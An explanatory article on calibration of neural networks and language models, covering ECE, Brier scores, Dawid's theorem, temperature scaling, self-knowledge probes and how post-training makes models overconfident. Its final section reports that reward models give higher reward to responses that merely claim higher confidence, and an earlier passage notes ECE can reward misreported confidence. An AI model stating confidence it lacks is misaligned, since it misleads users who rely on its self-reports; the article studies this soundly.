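# Calibration of neural networks and language models, and what it shows about AI self-assessment

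## What does calibration measure, and why is it a weak test?

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that turn out right, over a stated set of questions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Likewise, a neural network that labels images or a language model that answers exam questions should be right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out much of the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, with rain as the usual example. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it to study how far people can rely on a network's own estimate of its chance of being right.

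Calibration is a useful but weak test. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the subject, and it can also be certain that it is calibrated when it isn't.

A claim that a language model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token. A base model has been trained only to do this, on large amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using imitation of examples, human preferences or rewards for correct answers. Researchers measure confidence in both kinds of model in three ways, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods accordingly. The answer probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Agreement among repeated samples is the share of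 answers that match when the model is asked the same question many times. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when asked how likely the answer is to be right. These measures can differ greatly, and even a single measure can change with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average answer probability, adjusted for length, was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

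### The measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. No finite test can check this condition directly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers get round the problem by sorting answers into bins, for instance all those with confidence between 60% and 70%. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so an alarming point may rest on a handful of them.

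Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. With n answers in all, and Bₘ standing for the answers in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf their average confidence. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins.

ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common inputs, where one always has outcome 0 and the other always has outcome 1. A predictor that gives 50% to both has an ECE of zero. If the predictions change to 49.999% and 50.001%, the ECE without bins rises to almost 0.5, because each prediction is now assessed separately and is off by almost 0.5. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle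 bin and the ECE is still zero, but an even number separates them and gives almost 0.5. ECE figures computed with different bins may therefore not be comparable.

A separate property, discrimination, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would make a well-calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

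The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose an answer's true chance of being right is q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

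Expected calibration error (ECE) can reward forecasters for misreporting their confidence. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argued that a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to hedge in the short run. Suppose a forecaster has given 70% to nine answers, of which six were right, and is 99% sure of the tenth. Reporting 99% will almost certainly leave the ECE at about 0.03. Reporting 70% would hide the forecaster's real confidence, but it would almost certainly bring the record to seven out of ten and the ECE to zero.

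### A thousand questions

Three hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Model B gives 95% to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 32.5% to the other 400, of which 130 are right. Model C gives every answer 90%.

| Model | Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
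| B | 95% on 600, 32.5% on 400 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.116 |
| C | 90% on all 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A gives the same confidence to its 300 wrong answers as to its 700 right ones, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. With B, a user can set aside the 400 answers with lower confidence and find 270 of the 300 errors. B's AUROC is 0.857, which is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one. Of the 210,000 pairs, B gives the right answer higher confidence in 153,900 and ties in 52,200, and each tie counts as half. C is no better than A at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it is also overconfident. Its Brier score of 0.25 is the same as that of a model that gives every answer 50% confidence.

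*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) sets out a long-known decomposition of the Brier score into the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the frequency observed at that level. The refinement part is the variance of outcomes within each level. A's 0.21 and B's 0.116 are all refinement, while C's 0.25 is 0.04 of calibration error plus the same 0.21 of refinement as A. Anyone who has seen C's results can turn C into A by relabelling its 90% as 70%, but no relabelling can turn A into B, because A has never sorted the questions. Foster and Hart locate expertise in this sorting, and conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

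Their opposite example to model A is a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain on every day when it rains and 25% on every day when it does not. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0% would make the forecasts perfect.

The Brier score is also limited because it depends on how hard the questions are. No one can average below 0.25 in the long run on tosses of a fair coin. Comparing Brier scores is therefore meaningful only when the forecasts are for the same outcomes. If models are rating their confidence in their own answers, their scores need to be compared alongside their accuracy.

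### Certainty of one's own calibration

Statisticians were familiar with Model A's method. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) notes in passing that a forecaster who always announced the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated. The paper's main result is about how forecasters must regard their own calibration.

The forecaster in the theorem is coherent, meaning its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so it would never accept as fair a set of bets that is sure to lose. It starts with a probability distribution Π over everything that might happen and updates it each day on everything it has learned. On day i − 1 it forecasts an event Sᵢ, such as rain on day i. The outcome Yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The forecast Ỹᵢ is the probability of Sᵢ under Π, given everything known by day i − 1.

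Now let anyone pick a test set of days. Put ξᵢ = 1 if day i is in the set and 0 otherwise. The choice may depend on the forecast and on the whole past, but not on the outcome of the day itself; otherwise a critic could simply pick the dry days. After k days,

- νₖ = Σ ξᵢ is the number of days in the test set,
- pₖ = (1/νₖ) Σ ξᵢYᵢ is the share of them on which the event happened,
- πₖ = (1/νₖ) Σ ξᵢỸᵢ is the average forecast for them.

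The theorem is that, with Π-probability one, if νₖ → ∞ then pₖ − πₖ → 0. When the test set is all days with a forecast near 30%, this is ordinary calibration, but the result also holds for Mondays, days after a storm, or any other set chosen without foresight. The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error Yᵢ − Ỹᵢ has an expected value of zero given the past. The sum of these errors therefore grows more slowly than the number of days in the test set, so their average goes to zero.

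The theorem holds "with Π-probability one", where Π is the forecaster's own distribution. It therefore describes what the forecaster believes about its record, which may differ from the actual record.

Dawid found this troubling. In his example, a forecaster names a temperature each day that tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Over many days, the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. An onlooker would see strong evidence that the forecasts are too low. But under Π the days are independent events with probability one half each, so the run was a fluke and the next day's chance is still even. The forecaster can learn from experience, but the next forecast already includes everything learned, so the forecaster can never believe that this forecast needs correcting. The forecaster must dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated, in Dawid's words, "however strong the evidence against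 him might be". Strictly, a forecaster who adjusts forecasts because of a bad record is being incoherent.

Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper when it appeared, accepted the theorem but disputed that it was cause for alarm. He pointed out that coherence is a mild requirement, since a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. To write down Π in full, one would also have to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery and decide in advance how to respond to each, which no human can do. And no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a statement about a limit. These points explain how a reasonable person avoids Dawid's predicament, but they don't change the main conclusion. Every coherent forecaster, good or bad, is certain of its own long-run calibration, so that certainty is no evidence of calibration.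 Seidenfeld drew the same conclusion and called long-run calibration "otiose" as a ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another.

### Adversaries and ignorant forecasters

Dawid had wondered whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated whatever happened, which would resolve the conflict. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. The argument uses an adversary who controls the weather and knows the forecasting method. Whenever the forecast is x, the adversary makes it rain with probability f(x), where f(x) never equals x. Among days with the same forecast, the long-run frequency of rain then differs from the forecast. In a simpler version that also works, the adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

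*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) shows that any given forecasting method is miscalibrated on most sequences, in the topological sense that the sequences on which it is calibrated form a negligible set. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of days. Whatever the first player does, the second can follow the crude strategy for long enough to push the average error, on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days, to at least a quarter. The second player can do this repeatedly, so the error never settles to zero.

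"Typical" here is a topological term and does not mean probable. A coherent forecaster gives probability one to a set that is topologically negligible, and nobody has reason to think that actual weather depends on forecasts in a way that makes them fail. Belot allows that the matter is far from a working statistician's concerns. He objects to the idea that rationality could require certainty of success at a task when success is rare among the possibilities under consideration.

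All this assumes that the adversary can foresee the forecast. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize, for example by tossing a coin to choose between 30% and 60%, can be calibrated on every sequence. The adversary may know the method and all past forecasts, but has to choose the day's weather before knowing how the coin lands.

A later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. The proof restricts forecasts to 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster loses an amount equal to its calibration error. If the adversary must announce its strategy in advance, including any randomization, the forecaster can work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over a long enough game, the expected error will then be no more than 1/k. By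 the minimax theorem, the basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, what each side can guarantee doesn't depend on who announces a strategy first. So some randomized forecasting strategy must do as well against every sequence, even without knowing the adversary's strategy in advance.

The argument doesn't depend on any facts about weather, so a forecaster who knows no meteorology can pass the calibration test as surely as one who knows the true probabilities.

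Foster and Vohra report that ignorant forecasters can pass other tests besides calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test gives a result in finite time and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably by randomizing. But this strategy may require an impractical amount of computation. For example, an ignorant forecaster can pass one quick test only if it can factor large numbers. Comparing two forecasters is also easier than certifying one, and proper scoring rules are well suited to such comparisons.

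### What calibration is still good for

Calibration is still useful, because people use forecasts to make decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without it in the rain is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry it whenever that chance is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, someone who has only the forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to it. Gopalan and Hu prove that this holds for every decision of this kind, and that only perfectly calibrated forecasts guarantee it. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, reach a matching result for forecasts made in sequence. They show that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in the long run from treating the forecasts as true, whatever one's (bounded) gains and losses.

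The three models show how much the guarantee helps a user. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 4, so users act only when the model's confidence is at least 80%. A user of model C acts on all 1,000 answers and loses 500 overall. A user of model A never acts, and so neither gains nor loses. A user of model B acts on the 600 answers with 95% confidence and gains 450. Calibration kept A's user from losing, but B's user gained because B's confidence scores also separated the answers that were more likely to be right from the rest.

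Calibration also becomes more demanding when it must hold within more groups. Suppose that 500 of the questions are on history, where model A gets 90% right, and 500 are on chemistry, where it gets 50%. Its flat 70% is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 points in each subject. To be calibrated in both, it would have to give 90% to the history answers and 50% to the chemistry answers, and it would then discriminate to some extent between right and wrong answers. Similarly, a medical risk score may be right on average but wrong for patients with an unusual history. The stronger requirement is called multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) showed that, for any collection of large enough subgroups, there is a predictor that is approximately calibrated on all of them at once and only slightly more complex than the description of the subgroups.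 According to Gopalan and Hu, multicalibration on a rich enough collection also guarantees low prediction error, which plain calibration never does.

Much then depends on who picks the groups and how well they choose. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that keeps repeating two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is right overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. It fails only if someone checks the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. They add that a forecaster can start out knowing nothing and still, in the long run, pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. But to pass the check on days that follow two dry ones, the forecaster must learn the pattern well enough to give rain a probability near 100% on those days.

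These results apply to AI unevenly. Dawid's theorem concerns a forecaster's opinion of its own calibration when it learns outcomes day by day. A language model answering a fixed set of test questions ordinarily gets no outcomes between questions, and researchers compare its confidence with an answer key rather than scoring its opinion of its own calibration. Dawid thought his dilemma harmless for "a constructed statistical system" such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users would trust it only tentatively and would modify or discard it once its predictions clashed with the facts. An answer key provides that kind of outside check, and a model can fail it, as some of the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested did. But a model can still reach an ECE of zero as model A does, by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on the test. Only a measure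 such as AUROC or the Brier score on the same answers will distinguish it from model B.

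## Are neural networks and language models calibrated, and do they know what they know?

Calibration varies between models, and a model can be well calibrated on one kind of question but not on another. Image classifiers were mostly overconfident in 2017, but several newer ones are well calibrated or underconfident. Large base language models are well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but much less so on unfamiliar tasks. It is harder to show that a model's confidence reflects knowledge of itself. Most of what researchers have measured looks like an estimate of how hard a question is for models in general, with a small part specific to the model.

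### Image classifiers

Researchers in 2005 found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no classification tasks, but Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that newer networks were not. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

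Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. ECE rose when they added layers, made the layers wider, or used batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, even well past the point where accuracy was best. They did not claim that any of these features caused the miscalibration.

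Their explanation is about the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each picture, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right category. This is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the network would do best by giving the true probabilities. But a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly, and it can then lower its loss further by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right category from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that picture from 0.105 to 0.010. The network becomes nearly certain about everything, including new pictures that it gets wrong. In one training run, the loss on test pictures rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more pictures correctly.

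Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple correction worked well. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before that step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the scores for three categories are 4, 2 and 0.

1. With T = 1, which changes nothing, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 63.0, so the top category gets 54.6 / 63.0, or 0.87.
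2. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the exponentials 7.4, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 11.1, and the top category gets 0.67.

The first category still has the highest probability, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. A T below 1 would have made the probabilities more extreme. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples the network has not trained on.

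On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits thousands of numbers, raised it to 25.49% because it overfitted the small validation set. Mattei and Loureiro (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes the chosen category. They also point out that a network may get every example in a small validation set right. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes the network completely certain of every answer.

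Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found that calibration hadn't kept getting worse as networks grew, although after 2017 it had seemed that it might. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and among the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolution, the main operation in LeNet and ResNet, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but usually better calibrated on heavily blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered ones.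 The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. In one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.018 whether the initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most. They also found that more accurate models could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used for ECE.

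Even more recent image models are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that one of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But when they corrupted the images, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so models that had started out underconfident became better calibrated without any correction. Temperature scaling removed that initial underconfidence, and for a model called EVA it made ECE worse by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of corruption. On four medical image datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, so the advantage of newer architectures seems to depend on the data.

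### Language models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. The test sets included MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a broad mix of tasks. The largest models were well calibrated, even on questions designed to mislead language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear link between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

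Calibration depended heavily on the answer format. A model that answers in its own words divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Lettered options avoid this because each answer is a single token. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the option in full.

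Ordinary multiple choice also lets a model succeed by comparing the options. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could judge each option on its own by replacing the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. Newer models still have this problem. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), special training raised accuracy on such questions to only 57.7%, far below accuracy on the standard ones.

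### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they asked about one answer at a time. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". On answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

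The model's own answers were harder for it to judge. The researchers sampled its answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage from a story. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. One likely reason is that a model's wrong answers are ones it had already rated as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

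Two changes helped. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt improved calibration more than discrimination. These examples came from the same test set, so they may also have shown the model how often its answers to such questions were right. The second change was to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. For a question about the third president of the United States, it might see James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and then be asked whether Monroe is correct. This helped a lot on tasks with short answers but less on programming and maths problems, where answers are long. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

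### Predicting success before answering

P(True) applies to a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer it correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know".

1. The model answers each trivia question 30 times, with random sampling, so that its answers can vary.
2. If 20 answers are right and 10 wrong, the question goes into the training data 30 times, with 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
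3. The researchers add a small extra output to the model and train the whole network to predict these labels. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for this question is two-thirds.

P(IK) is therefore a success rate, which is not always the same as knowledge. AI researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where a random guess is right about three times in four.

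On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.864 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The next table gives results for the largest model when trained on trivia alone and when trained on all the tasks except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
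|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Trivia training transferred well to arithmetic, but only weakly to LAMBADA and GSM8K. Calibration transferred worse than discrimination. On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia ranked the questions in nearly the right order, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic itself. On LAMBADA, it gave low confidence to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would have scored. Training on four tasks improved the results on GSM8K, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there.

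Newer models show a similar gap when asked to predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

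### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

The title of Kadavath and colleagues' paper suggests that models know something about themselves, but P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is. An experienced examiner can predict that few candidates will answer an obscure question correctly, without knowing anything about any particular candidate.

Some of their results fit either explanation. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The increase is right, but the article would make the question easier for any model that could read it.

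To test whether P(IK) reflects self-knowledge or only general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The models mostly got the same trivia questions right, so the comparison focused on the 650 that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, A's scores should not have been higher on the questions that only A could answer. A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on those questions and 40.8% on the ones that only B could answer. B's averages were 47.7% on the questions that only B could answer and 40.9% on the ones that only A could. Each model's higher average on the questions it could answer is consistent with self-knowledge,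 but the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

A second experiment gave a mixed result. The researchers trained each model to predict A's successes, and separately to predict B's. The two models predicted A's successes equally well (AUROC 0.863), but B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 against 0.846).

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated this kind of test on newer and larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from MMLU questions alone, whether each of the two would answer correctly. The AUROC results were:

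| Whose answers | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Qwen was slightly better at predicting both, so its advantage on its own answers may only mean that it was the better predictor. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen's lead in judging Llama's grew to 0.875 against 0.788, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. Xiao and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers in other model families or in tests without training. In one such test with five models, Qwen3-8B judged the other four models' answers better than those models judged their own.

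These tests used all the questions, and most questions can't reveal self-knowledge because similar models tend to succeed and fail together. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself. In their test of ability across exam subjects, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, as largely the same subjects were hard for all of them. Even on tests of behaviour where models differed much more, a model's predictions about itself were usually no better than its predictions about AI systems in general.

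Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where two models differed, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done. They recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a question but before it answered, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict success from that activity. On the full sets of questions, probes usually predicted a model's success as well from another model's activity as from its own. On factual questions where the models differed, the model's own activity was more informative. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 of AUROC on trivia when the comparison included a fourth, larger model. There was no advantage on maths questions.

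This subset may exaggerate the size of the effect. When only one of two models can answer a question, any sign in the other model's activity that it will succeed implies that the first model will fail, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. But such a sign would itself be information specific to one model, so the finding still supports a limited form of self-knowledge about facts.

A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and maths is that whether a model remembers a fact depends partly on accidents of its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage on factual questions was absent in the network's early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving memories.

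Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar divide with probes trained on trivia. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on questions it got wrong from its average on questions it got right, and used the result to score new questions. The method transferred to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it beat predictors that used only the question's text by 4 to 22 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). It failed on GSM8K, where P(IK) trained on trivia had also largely failed. The comparison shows that a model's internal activity contains information those predictors didn't extract from the text, but not that this information is specific to that model, because the researchers didn't test probes on another model's activity.

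For most questions, then, a different model can estimate the chance of success about as well as the model itself, if it has a record of past answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such records from eight models, including its own. Qwen3-8B predicted its own successes better than a copy trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also estimated the chance that answers from Llama3-70B, a model almost nine times its size, were correct, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025. Llama3-70B's own P(True), without such training, had an AUROC of 0.584 and an ECE of 0.200.

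## Why does post-training damage calibration, and can it be repaired?

GPT-4 lost much of its calibration during post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows this with reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU exam questions. The diagrams cover the probabilities each model gave to all four options of a question. The base model was "highly calibrated", and the post-trained model was significantly worse. The two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions of a range of exams, so post-training had not made the model less knowledgeable.

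OpenAI did not explain the change. It disclosed that post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but withheld the data and details of the method, citing competition and safety. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

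An experiment from the year before suggests that such damage can be superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that an Anthropic model was badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations. On a question with two options, this temperature turns a confidence of 99% into 86%, and 95% into 76%. One fitted number can't restore lost knowledge, so the model's probabilities must still have held most of the information, in exaggerated form. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

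### Why pretraining calibrates and rewards do not

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that starts with the base model. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives 70% to its preferred answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether that answer is right is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

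If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on all these questions, and raised the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, the loss would fall to 0.673. Pretraining optimizes only this kind of loss, so it should make such a simple improvement and remove the gap.

The full argument has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

1. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
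2. Pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, which earlier researchers supported with a proof of a weaker claim.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, from the question alone, how its own answers would be distributed. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer it has to adjust every sentence that leads there, starting with the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this information could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but not that training would teach it to.

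The model needs to know only what it is likely to answer, not what the right answer is.

To test the theory, the researchers had each model answer every question 50 times. For most tasks, a second language model grouped the answers that meant the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

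Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example responses, and a version trained first by imitation and then on people's preferences between responses. Imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining, and the version trained only that way after pretraining was much better calibrated than the preference-trained one. This fits the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training but doesn't predict miscalibration either. However, the comparison covers a single family of models, and the preference-trained version had also had more training.

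Rewarding right answers can make a model overconfident. If one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, a model that gives them in those proportions will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first will be right 60% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, though that answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. Rewards based on preferences can have the same effect, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to this "preference collapse". Its remedy is further fine-tuning on knowledge of the relevant subject, which can restore calibration without reducing performance. But if fine-tuning raises performance beyond a certain point, calibration suffers, and the method has to add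 a penalty for calibration error.

Step-by-step reasoning also upset calibration, even in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. On maths problems, these models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model's most common answer across 50 samples was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. The theory allows for this, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. To check this explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models also tended to be well calibrated.

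### What assistants say about their confidence

Most users never see a model's probabilities, so the confidence an assistant states matters more to them. Reward models seem to encourage assistants to sound sure. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a standard test of reward models, which pairs better responses with worse ones, and attached a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. A language model trained with such a reward model is therefore rewarded for claiming to be sure.

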